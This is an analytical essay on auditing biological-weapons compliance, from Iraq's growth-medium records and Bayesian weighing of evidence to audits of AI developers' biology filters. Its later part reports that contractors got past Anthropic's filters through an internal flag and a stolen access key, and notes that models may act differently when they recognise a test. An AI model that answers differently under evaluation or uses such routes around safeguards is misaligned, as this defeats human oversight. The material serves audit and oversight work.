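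Iraqi scientists also gave the group an explanation for part of the missing record. They said their staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991, and that they had been too frightened of him to tell anyone. If that is true, UNMOVIC was right that Iraq's account was false but drew the wrong conclusion from that.

Iraq was to blame for much of this. UNSCOM had good reason to insist that Iraq prove its claims, since Iraq controlled the information and had lied for four years. In August 1998 Iraq had demanded the reverse, that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. But a rule about who must provide the proof only settles whether inspectors can close a file. A state that has burned its records will fail to prove its claims even if it has also destroyed its weapons, so its failure doesn't show whether any anthrax remains.

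### Where the method works in biology

The material balance exposed Iraq's programme because the illicit purchases far exceeded the country's small lawful demand. One year's imports were nearly 200 times hospitals' reported annual use, so a 50 per cent error in either figure would not have changed the conclusion. In a country with a large drug industry, factories might lawfully use thousands of tonnes, and a 1 per cent uncertainty in their records could hide purchases as large as Iraq's.

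Scale also helped inspectors because a large plant needs big fermenters, spare parts and regular deliveries, which few companies can supply. By asking those companies, an inspector can often establish the "acquired" entry for bulk imports even when the host lies about the other entries. UNSCOM called imports the only fixed point in its growth-medium balance.

The method would probably have missed the early stages of the same programme. Iraq began by buying tens of kilograms of medium. It said that it had bought the medium for its first production runs locally, but it had no documents for these purchases. Hospitals used up to 200 kg a year, so the early purchases could have passed for higher hospital demand during a bad winter. If Iraq had stopped there, it might have been able to keep denying the programme.

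Seed stocks, the small samples of a microbe from which a laboratory grows more, are even harder to account for because a laboratory can regrow whatever it uses. Supplier records can show at most whether a laboratory obtained a microbe. One company confirmed to UNSCOM that Iraq had tried to order dangerous strains of bacteria, which Iraq denied. This was useful evidence about intent, but UNSCOM could not use it to work out how much material Iraq had.

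An inspector can't make up for lost records by measuring more carefully. If somebody has burned an unknown amount of growth medium in a pit, digging may show that there was a fire but seldom how much was burned. The inspector should then report a range for each material and list the explanations that remain possible, including undocumented destruction. UNSCOM published minimum figures and warned that some rested on Iraqi estimates, but politicians tend to leave out such warnings when they quote the figures.

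Keeping a material balance from the start is easier than reconstructing one ten years later. By 1998 UNSCOM's biological inspectors had tagged 1,335 pieces of equipment, and Iraq was reporting twice a year on 91 sites, including breweries and universities. Kraatz-Wadsack argues that this monitoring deterred Iraq from restarting its programme, and notes that nobody has found evidence of banned biological work there between 1995 and 1998. This doesn't prove that monitoring prevented such work, since Iraq may have had other reasons to stop. But once inspectors have tagged a fermenter, they have the much simpler task of checking whether it is still there and what it has made since their last visit.

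## Reaching a conclusion when evidence is missing

Most inspections end with gaps in the evidence, such as a burned ledger or an unanswered question. The inspector still has to tell a government how strong the remaining evidence is. Simple arithmetic helps, mainly because people tend to give a single warning sign too much weight.

### What one alarm is worth

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country has 1,000 biological facilities and that five of them are breaking the BWC. Inspectors use a check that catches 60 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent facilities. On average, the results would look like this:

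| Group | Violators | Innocent facilities | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the first check | 3 | about 50 | about 6% |
| Flagged by a second, independent check too | 1.8 | 2.5 | about 42% |
| Cleared by the first check | 2 | about 945 | about 0.2% |

The first check flags about 53 facilities, of which three are violators. Most of the alarms are false because innocent facilities far outnumber violators, as they do when software scans thousands of laboratories.

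The same calculation is often easier in odds. Before any check, the odds that a particular facility is in violation are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. A flag is twelve times as likely at a violator (60 per cent) as at an innocent facility (5 per cent), so it multiplies the odds by 12, a figure called the likelihood ratio. A second independent flag multiplies the odds by 12 again, to 144 to 199, a probability of about 42 per cent. A clean result multiplies the odds by about 0.42, because 40 per cent of violators and 95 per cent of innocent facilities would get one.

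A facility that fails the first check but passes the second still has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being in violation, five times the average. Inspectors who wait for a facility to fail both checks before acting will miss about three in five violators, so one failed check should be enough for a closer look.

### When two checks count as one

The 42 per cent figure assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. Suppose software flags an institute because a customs database lists a huge purchase of growth medium in its name, and an analyst then flags it too after reading its import history. If a distributor entered the wrong buyer, both flags are wrong for the same reason. In the illustration, if half of the innocent facilities that failed the first check also fail the second, two flags imply a risk of about 7 per cent instead of 42.

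An inspector can ask whether a second check would have a good chance of being right if the first were wrong. If the first check relied on a customs file, a swab from a drain would meet this standard because a clerical error at customs wouldn't affect it, but rereading the file would probably repeat the error. Shared sources also weaken results that show nothing suspicious. For example, two auditors of the same ledger will both miss an unrecorded cash purchase.

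### How much a refusal proves

If 90 per cent of violators and 40 per cent of innocent organisations would refuse a request for access, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by 90 divided by 40, or 2.25. For a facility that has attracted no other suspicion, the risk rises from 0.5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. For one that a check has already flagged, it rises from about 6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

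On these figures, agreement is stronger evidence than refusal. Only 10 per cent of violators would agree, against 60 per cent of innocent organisations, so agreement divides the odds of a violation by six. This holds only if the host grants the access that inspectors asked for. Soviet officials let visitors into Obolensk but kept them out of the plague laboratories, and partial access of that kind is much less useful as evidence.

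Estimates of detection, false-alarm and refusal rates are usually guesses. Inspectors could measure detection and false-alarm rates through practice inspections with planted violations, but few organisers have run them. An analyst could estimate how often innocent organisations refuse by counting refusals of routine, voluntary requests, though some of those that refused may not have been innocent. The refusal rate for violators is the hardest of the three to estimate because there are only a handful of confirmed state programmes, and their governments faced very different pressures. Iraq, for example, was answering to the Security Council.

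How much a refusal of access should raise suspicion depends mostly on how often innocent organisations refuse. If 90 per cent of guilty organisations would refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by 9 when 10 per cent of innocent ones would also refuse, but by only about 1.1 when 80 per cent would. The rate for innocent organisations is therefore best estimated from similar organisations under similar governments. An inspector can infer very little from a refusal by a defence laboratory that has never admitted a foreigner, but much more from a refusal by a university that normally admits anyone with an appointment.

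Several refusals can also come from a single decision. If a ministry decides to give an inspector nothing, and ten of its laboratories then each refuse a request, the inspector has learned about only one decision. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 for each refusal would raise them more than three thousandfold, far more than one decision justifies.

### The Wuhan Institute of Virology

The best-known case of missing laboratory evidence concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese state institute that studies bat coronaviruses in the city where doctors found the first known cases of Covid-19. The main question is whether a research accident started the pandemic. An accident in peaceful research would not breach the BWC, so the dispute is mostly about safety, but it raises the same problem of how to judge research when the records are closed.

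In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for a search for the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. WHO and China agreed the terms of a study that July. The terms covered early patients, markets, animals and viral genomes, but did not provide for an audit of any laboratory. WHO had no legal right of entry, and Chinese experts made up half of the joint team that reported in March 2021. The foreign members spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but the institute's representatives assured the visitors that staff followed the proper procedures.

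The joint WHO-China team studying the origins of COVID-19 called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" as the source. It had too little evidence about the laboratories to justify such a strong conclusion, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said at the time that the hypothesis needed further investigation.

In November 2021 he set up an advisory group of 27 scientists, which published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) on 27 June 2025. The group had no raw data from any source. It lists what it and WHO had asked for:

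| Request | Addressed to | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff health records, safety files, past audits and interviews at Wuhan laboratories | China | Refused or not provided |
| 508 viral sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | A Chinese state database | Not released |
| Genetic data from samples taken at the Huanan market in January 2020 | China | Released in 2023 |
| Data behind intelligence assessments | United States | Not granted |
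| Data behind a government assessment | Germany | Germany said that it was still preparing its report |

China proposed instead that investigators look at laboratories in other countries that had done similar research.

WHO's advisers judged that most of the available published evidence supported an animal origin, and that the Huanan market had played a significant role in early spread. They could not say whether the virus first infected people there. They found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural evolution. They wrote that they could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident, because they did not have the records they needed to assess it. Tedros said that all hypotheses "must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025).

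Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) described the group's findings as widely criticised for failing to break new ground. But without new data, the group had few honest ways to reach a new conclusion. In a later article, Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original 27 members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that there can be no certainty about when, where and how the virus reached people until more information appears.

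That wording is careful, but a reader could still misunderstand "most of the evidence". Scientists anywhere could study viral genomes and published case data, while only the Chinese authorities could give access to the laboratories' sick-leave records. Papers about animals would therefore outnumber papers based on laboratory records even if the laboratory explanation were true, so counting papers would be a poor way to weigh the two explanations.

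Many early patients had links to the market, but the first case definition made such a link one of the ways to qualify, so doctors were more likely to find these patients. Early cases also clustered around the market on a map, and the cluster remains when researchers exclude everyone with a known link to the market. The map therefore adds evidence beyond those known links, though WHO's advisers warn that clinics nearer the market may have supplied more data.

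Both explanations also lack the strongest evidence that could support them. For an accident, this would be an infected employee, or a record that a laboratory had the virus or its immediate ancestor before the outbreak. For an animal origin, it would be an infected animal, or traces of one on the farms that supplied the market. The closest known relatives of the virus, including one that the Wuhan institute held as an uncultured bat sample, are too genetically distant to be its direct source.

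China's refusal to open the laboratory files is some evidence of an accident, because an innocent institute with good records could have used them to defend itself. But the decision may not have been the institute's, and Chinese authorities also withheld market data that might have supported an animal origin, so the government may be controlling information in general. If we guess that it would refuse to open the laboratory files 95 per cent of the time after an accident and 80 per cent of the time without one, the refusal multiplies the odds of an accident by about 1.2. If we change the second guess to 20 per cent, it multiplies them by nearly 5, and nobody has the data to show which guess is right.

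The published evidence favours an animal origin, but a laboratory accident remains possible. No independent investigator has examined the Wuhan laboratories, so we cannot conclude that they were safe, but their secrecy does not prove that an accident happened.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022 the problem was almost the reverse. An accuser produced a great deal of material and the accused governments replied, but the accusation did not persuade most other states.

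After invading Ukraine, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological work. It compiled a dossier that eventually exceeded 300 pages and took it to the Security Council three times between March and May, according to SIPRI (2023). Each time, the UN disarmament office said it had no indications to support the allegations, as The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) notes. That reply was weaker than it sounds, because the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, as the office's head, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told the Council in March.

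Russia then asked for a formal consultative meeting under Article V of the BWC. The members had held only one before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop pests on it. That meeting also ended without agreement, and Think Global Health reports that the members published very little about it.

The second meeting took place mainly from 5 to 9 September 2022, and 89 member states took part. Russia presented its case on the first day, and Ukraine and the United States replied on that day and the next. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) notes that the meeting was private, that nobody kept summary records, and that it reached no consensus on the outcome. Outsiders can read the working papers that states chose to publish, but not the discussions in which delegates questioned them.

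The Russian Foreign Ministry argued in *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) that public health in Ukraine was relevant to judging the purpose of the laboratories there. Comparing the diseases a laboratory studies with those common in the country is reasonable, but a mismatch would be weak evidence of a military purpose in this case. Countries study rare diseases to recognise them when they appear, and Ukraine had inherited Soviet pathogen collections that the American programme was meant to help secure.

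In *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Price (2022) announced for the State Department that the United States had dispelled Russia's allegations. The positions of other governments are more informative, because the United States was one of the accused. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, eight states gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine. Alliances explain some of those positions, so they were not all independent judgements. Still, no state other than Russia formally accused either country.

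According to UNODA, in October Russia became the first state to use Article VI of the convention, which allows a member to complain to the Security Council. Russia asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one failed without a veto. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find the evidence convincing.

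The Council declined to investigate, and one of the states voting on the complaint was a subject of it, so the vote does not show that the laboratories complied with the treaty. Russia failed to establish its claim, and no international inspector tested it. Russia's accusation adds little evidence on its own, because Moscow had made similar claims about Georgia and then declined to send experts to look. An accusation that a government would make whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

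The dispute revived in June 2026. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reported the Russian Defence Ministry's view of documents released by Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence. In May she had announced an investigation into American funding of 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. The ministry said the documents showed that American officials had concealed information. It also pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories where scientists had studied the pathogens that cause plague, anthrax, Ebola and other diseases.

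If the ministry described the map correctly, it shows activity but not its purpose, since public-health laboratories in many countries study plague and anthrax. Concealment would be a fair reason to ask more questions, and documents from the accused government deserve more attention than another Russian dossier. But those documents would support the accusation only if they showed material that fails the purpose test, or some work on weapons.

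According to Kommersant, Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, has since said that Ukraine and the United States still have not answered Russia's questions, and that this shows they cannot dispute the facts. Even a complete failure to answer would not have proved the charge, and the final report of the 2022 meeting records that both countries did respond there. His complaint must therefore be that their answers were inadequate or that newer questions remain open.

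### Wording a finding

A report that offers only "guilty" and "innocent" forces its authors to overstate one or the other. A better report would grade each claim separately, on a scale such as this:

- **Violation established:** several independent kinds of evidence agree, and the inspectors have tested the innocent explanations.
- **Serious concern:** the evidence points to a violation, but an innocent explanation remains plausible.
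- **Unresolved:** the inspectors could not obtain enough evidence to favour either answer.
- **No evidence of violation found:** the inspectors looked in places where they would have had a reasonable chance of finding one.
- **Claim confirmed:** positive evidence supports a specific statement, such as that a tank made animal vaccine between January and June.

The list leaves out "compliant" because that finding would have to cover every room and every year, and no inspection covers that much. The value of "no evidence found" depends on how good the search was. In the illustration, a full check that found nothing lowered the estimated risk from 0.5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the inspectors saw only a tenth of the site, and their chances of both detection and false alarm fell in proportion, the same clean result would lower it only to about 0.47 per cent. If both reports said only "no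 evidence found", a reader couldn't tell which check had been done.

Each finding should come with the inspectors' on-site record of requests and refusals. Visitors to Georgia's Lugar Center were right to report only that they had observed nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. The phrase "unaccounted for" also needs care. In 2003, inspectors and governments moved too easily from saying that Iraq could not account for some of its anthrax to saying that it might still have it.

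The report should also record dissent and the reasons for it. Three members of WHO's advisory group asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth asked for the same and resigned two weeks before publication. The published text gives no reasons, so readers cannot tell whether they objected to the evidence, the wording or the politics. A more helpful footnote states that another member, Maria Guzman, disagreed with including an evaluation of a possible laboratory incident. It doesn't explain why, but readers at least know which part she disputed.

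### The American compliance reports

The US government publishes the most prominent regular verdicts on compliance with the BWC. Apparently the latest edition is the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which came out in April 2025 and covers 2024. It names four of the treaty's then 186 members:

| State | Finding | Main evidence in the public text |
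|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, in violation of Articles I and II | Ability to produce and engineer agents; no annual return since 1990 |
| Russia | Has an offensive programme, in violation of Articles I and II | Renovation of a military institute; military sites missing from returns; an incomplete account of the Soviet programme |
| Iran | Concern under Article I | Toxin research and flexible production capacity; only two returns since 2011, both incomplete |
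| China | Concern under Article I; too little information to judge Article II | Military research on toxins; two former weapons plants missing from returns |

The department grades its findings well. It uses "violation" when it has determined that a state broke an obligation, and "compliance concern" when there is reason for doubt but the facts or the law are uncertain. It defines a biological warfare programme as an effort that a country's leaders have approved. This helps explain Iran's lower grade, because the department admits it doesn't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

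The findings of two violations go well beyond the public evidence. For North Korea, that evidence is mostly about what the country could do. The Stimson Center found nothing in the official public record to suggest that North Korea had an advanced programme, which does not mean that it had none. For Russia, the department writes that renovated buildings "could support its present-day offensive program". This assumes that the programme exists, so it cannot be used as evidence that it does. Russia's false and partial declarations about the Soviet era are better evidence, but mainly about the past.

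Classified annexes may contain what is missing. The department says some findings appear only there, so a country's absence from the public edition doesn't mean Washington thinks it compliant. The department also lists the kinds of source it considers, such as intelligence, open sources and diplomacy, but seldom says which of them supports a particular BWC finding. The Federation of American Scientists made this long-standing complaint about the 2020 edition in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, and a Russian spokeswoman dismissed the next edition as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so, but a reader without a security clearance can't easily refute it.

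The department should also explain changes between editions. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*, the department said in 2012 that it was "unclear" whether Russia had met its BWC obligations. By the 2025 edition the finding was a violation, but the public text does not identify the evidence behind the change. The wording on China has also hardened, although the grade is the same. The 2021 edition, which GovInfo reproduces in part, referred to activities with "dual-use applications". The 2025 edition referred to "potential BW applications" and gave toxin research for possible military purposes as an example. New intelligence or a new political mood could explain both changes, so the department should say which paragraphs rest on new information.

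The department records no dissent in its report. Some disagreement presumably arises, because the department prepares the report with the agreement of the director of national intelligence and after consulting the Defense and Energy departments and the military. American intelligence agencies handled disagreement better in their declassified 2021 assessment of Covid-19's origins. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure with low confidence, one agency leaned towards a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not choose.

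The United States departs furthest from the rules it applies to others when it assesses its own conduct. The State Department states that all American activities in 2024 were consistent with the BWC, but offers little support beyond the annual returns and other voluntary measures, which it would not accept as sufficient from Iran. The nuclear finding on Burma in the same document is a better model. There, the department says that the available evidence "does not support a conclusion" that Burma broke the treaty, and that it is still concerned about Burma's lack of openness about past work.

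A reader who cannot see the annexes can still consider the department's record. In January 1984 it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the BWC, and Russia admitted to an offensive programme eight years later. According to the Arms Control Association, in 2005 the department named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological arms. The six included Cuba and Syria, which are not among the four in the 2025 edition. One confirmed accusation and two that have lapsed are too few to calculate an accuracy rate. The department could help by giving a confidence level for each finding and stating whether it is based on intercepted messages, purchases, witnesses or satellite images, which it could often do without identifying the source.

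## What to examine at an AI developer

AI developers also publish assessments of biological risk, but mostly of their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that its Claude models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August the company retroactively raised that rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It had discovered that about 50,000 contractors had been able to use its models without biology filters for eleven months, including February.

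### The scope of the audit

An auditor who only asked Claude questions about biology would have missed that gap. An audit needs to cover at least five things:

| What to examine | A typical claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| What the models can do | No model could replace a rare weapons expert | Strong results from a version that doesn't refuse requests |
| Coverage of the biology safeguards | The filters read all public traffic | More conversations in the billing system than in the filter's log |
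| Exemptions | Only vetted researchers can switch the filters off | Unfiltered accounts that are missing from the list of exemptions |
| Biological training data | The company removed hazardous material | Copies of that material in the training files |
| Laboratory work | The company runs no experiments | Invoices from contract laboratories or DNA suppliers |

Most of the earlier methods also apply to an AI developer. A system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model, is a declaration, so an auditor can break it into dated claims and keep every superseded version. Auditors can use invoices as inspectors used suppliers' records in Iraq. As at Koltsovo, staff interviews are useful because a contractor who tests models all day may know more about what gets past a filter than the manager who wrote the policy.

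A developer that kept last year's conversations can often search all of them. This is the biggest advantage over a laboratory inspection, where nobody can recover what was in a fermenter a year earlier.

A thief can copy a trained model and leave the original in place, so counting the company's models won't reveal the theft. The copy can then run on someone else's computers without the company's filters, and even a perfect audit of the company's logs would miss it. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic still treats theft by governments as beyond the scope of its protections.

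Tests can also mislead because a model may recognise a test and answer differently, which is not a risk when swabbing for bacteria. An auditor may also test the wrong version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that several versions of a model exist during training, including a "helpful-only" one with no safeguards. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of all versions, including those that the company uses only internally. By August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that had not been through the company's full set of pre-release tests.

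### Anthropic's two weapon thresholds

Anthropic defines two levels of dangerous chemical and biological (CB) capability. A model has CB-1 capability if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has CB-2 capability if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic became less confident during 2026 that its models fell below CB-2. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced group produce a novel weapon. In June it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift" such groups. It still placed the model below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Anthropic gave the same grade, CB-1 but not CB-2, to Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

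The Next Web reports that Anthropic also narrowed the CB-2 threshold between its February and August risk reports, from a model that could "significantly help" the relevant groups to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company wrote that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give such groups significant uplift, so they would probably have met the old one.

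There is a reasonable case for the new wording. A good search engine significantly helps a scientist, so the old phrase might have covered tools that don't do the hardest part of the work. If very few people know how to do that part, a model that could do it in their place would let many more groups try.

The case against the new threshold is that expertise is only one way a model can help. Anthropic measures uplift by speed, scale and depth in its September threat report, but the new threshold mostly concerns depth. A state programme that already employs the experts might gain more from working three times as fast than from extra expertise. thezvi thinks replacing experts is a sensible scenario to put first, but worries about considering only that one. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which defeats the purpose of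 agreeing on it in advance.

A company that rewrites a threshold should grade its models under both wordings for about a year and publish both results. This would take little extra work, because the tests are the same. Readers could then see whether the grade stayed the same because of the model or because of the wording.

Even with a firm finding about a model, much of the risk estimate is guesswork. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given hostile group attempts an unprecedented weapon at 1 to 10 per cent, and its chance of success at 1 to 10 per cent. It puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or lets it escape, at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. He thinks several of these figures are too low. Multiplying them gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group, a 400-fold range. An auditor can test a model but not the intentions of an unknown group,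 and so should report on the model separately from the overall risk estimate.

### Comparing OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google set different thresholds. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known threat. It reserved "Critical" for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the whole process without a human. "High" is close to CB-1, while "Critical" is closer to the old wording of CB-2 than to the new one because it covers help to experts. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for biological and similar weapons, based on whether a model helps groups with low or medium resources to cause severe harm.

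In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In August 2025 Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which called for more testing. These labels partly reflect how cautious each company was, so they don't establish that OpenAI's system was more dangerous. An auditor would learn more by running the same tests on both companies' models with their refusals removed.

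Developers' failures are even harder to compare than their capabilities. The Next Web found that no rival had published an account of its safeguards comparable to Anthropic's, so Anthropic's longer list of known failures is only weak evidence that its safeguards are worse.

### What the tests measure

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it exam questions. The main criticism of these tests is that they measure knowledge, while making a weapon also takes practical skill, equipment and patience. Someone who has the right answer may still contaminate their cultures. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision to rely more on realistic tasks, comparisons with experts and trials that measure uplift directly.

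The best public example of such a trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group (roughly four people) and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (roughly five) completed the core sequence of tasks.

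This result offers limited reassurance because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even ten successes in the AI group against five in the other would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the uncertainty range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely.

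The volunteers also used models from mid-2025. Anthropic has since concluded that one of its models, without safeguards, could significantly help even well-resourced groups, so the trial is a poor basis for judging the models of late 2026 safe. Uplift trials will keep having this problem because recruiting and training novices takes months, and developers release new models in the meantime.

A trial with novices would be little use for CB-2, since that threshold concerns experts. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with both human-run studies and automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences. MCNAIR (2026), in an independent assessment of the public evidence for Anthropic's finding, points out that the finding depends on labour-intensive evaluations. These may well be the most realistic evaluations, but outsiders can't easily repeat them. An auditor could at least read the experts' raw scores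 and notes, including those of anyone who thought the model had crossed the threshold.

The auditor should also ask the company to write down, before testing starts, which results would change its mind. No single score marks the point at which a model can replace a rare expert, so the company has to use judgement. If it does so only after seeing the scores, with a launch date already set, it can find a reason to discount almost any of them.

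### The unfiltered contractor conversations

Anthropic's biology classifiers are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. The company released its first models with these classifiers in May 2025. For the next eleven months, however, they scanned none of the conversations on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers and try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic closed this gap in April 2026. Most of the about 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers, and together they generated around 133 million exchanges.

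The Next Web and thezvi both took these figures from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so their agreement confirms what Anthropic published, but not that the company counted correctly.

Anthropic says a software flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. The flag also switched off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking a known weapon. In a footnote, it adds that a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming (deliberately provoking a model into bad behaviour).

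When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and The Next Web describes what happened to them:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
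| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, but the review leaves room for doubt. If a hostile person was likely to get in through a red-teaming job, they could most easily have gone unnoticed in the red-teaming transcripts, and staff read only 30 of those 378. Thirty clean results are consistent with as many as 35 bad transcripts in the full set. A few people could have read the other 348 in a few days. The scan also covered only what the contractors wrote, so it could have missed a dangerous answer to an innocuous question.

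The argument about short conversations is fairly strong for novices, who would need repeated help. It is weaker for a skilled group stuck on one problem because, as thezvi points out, a single exchange might solve it.

In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in the same platforms to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biology filters that could block anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and, after reviewing the logs, judged the risk to be low.

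Anthropic published this voluntarily, and outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise. Its most useful admission is that the discovery makes it more likely that other similar gaps exist. In February the company had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A better filter would not have helped, because nobody had listed the traffic that was supposed to pass through it.

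### Reconciling the traffic

An auditor can look for such gaps by drawing up a material balance for conversations. In an invented example, a developer says that its biology filter reads every conversation except those of approved users. The auditor picks one month and calculates:

unexplained = total − filtered − exempt

| Entry | Conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 million | Billing system |
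| Filtered | 462 million | The filter's own log |
| Exempt | 26 million | Traffic from accounts on the exemption list |
| Unexplained | 12 million | |

The gap is only 2.4 per cent, but the developer should be able to explain nearly all of it, because computers count conversations much more precisely than people weigh powdered growth medium. A gap of the same size in a stock of medium might mean nothing.

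Suppose the developer finds that 7 million were automatic messages from its own systems, sent to check that the service is working. Another 2 million ran past midnight on the last day of the month, so the filter recorded them in the next month. The auditor can check both explanations, the second by looking for 2 million extra entries at the start of the next month's filter log. The remaining 3 million conversations all have a flag that nobody on the filter team recognises.

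The result depends heavily on the source of the total. If the auditor had taken it from the conversation log, and the flag switched off logging, the 3 million would have been missing from both sides and the balance would have been zero. The total should therefore come from something that the safety software can't affect, such as customers' bills, computing use or contractors' timesheets. At Anthropic, the 133 million exchanges over eleven months averaged roughly 400,000 a day. The vendors presumably charged for that work, so there should have been invoices for a large volume of traffic that the filters had never seen.

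### Who is exempt

The developer could also make the balance come to zero by counting all flagged traffic as exempt, so the auditor has to examine the exemptions too. Some are sensible, such as those for vaccine researchers, who need answers that a filter would block. Anthropic relaxes the life-science safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for individuals and organisations it has vetted through a verification programme.

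For each exemption, the list should give the user's name, the reason, the models covered, the person who approved it and the date it ends. The auditor can pick 50 entries at random and ask for the vetting files. It is equally important to start with accounts whose traffic went unfiltered and check whether they are on the list. Anthropic's contractors went unfiltered although nobody had decided to exempt them, so a check that started from the list would have missed them.

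Vetting also has to happen outside the conversation, because a user who types that she works at a vaccine institute has proved very little. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

Whole models can also be exempt. In February, Anthropic was still selling Claude Sonnet 4 with less extensive protections than Opus 4.6 because Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry. That is a fair reason, but the September threat report described a bird flu project that had used older, weaker models for weeks. An auditor should therefore test such models rather than assume they are harmless because they are old.

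Finally, a filter can screen every conversation and still let too much through. Anthropic says it changed the biology filter on Fable 5 after launch so that it would block fewer innocent requests. Staff rewrote the rules on what to allow, consulted experts, retrained the filter and verified that it would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. An auditor would want figures instead of "generally", showing how often the old and new filters each trigger on the same set of test requests. The auditor would also need the date of each change, because a good result in October doesn't show how the filter performed in June.

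### Searching and sampling the logs

Once the auditor knows which conversations exist, the next decision is how many to read. If a fraction *p* of conversations show some problem, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*:

| How common the problem is | Random conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
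| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Reading 3 million conversations at one minute each would take 28 people a year. If the readers recognised only 60 per cent of the bad ones, they would need to read 5 million conversations.

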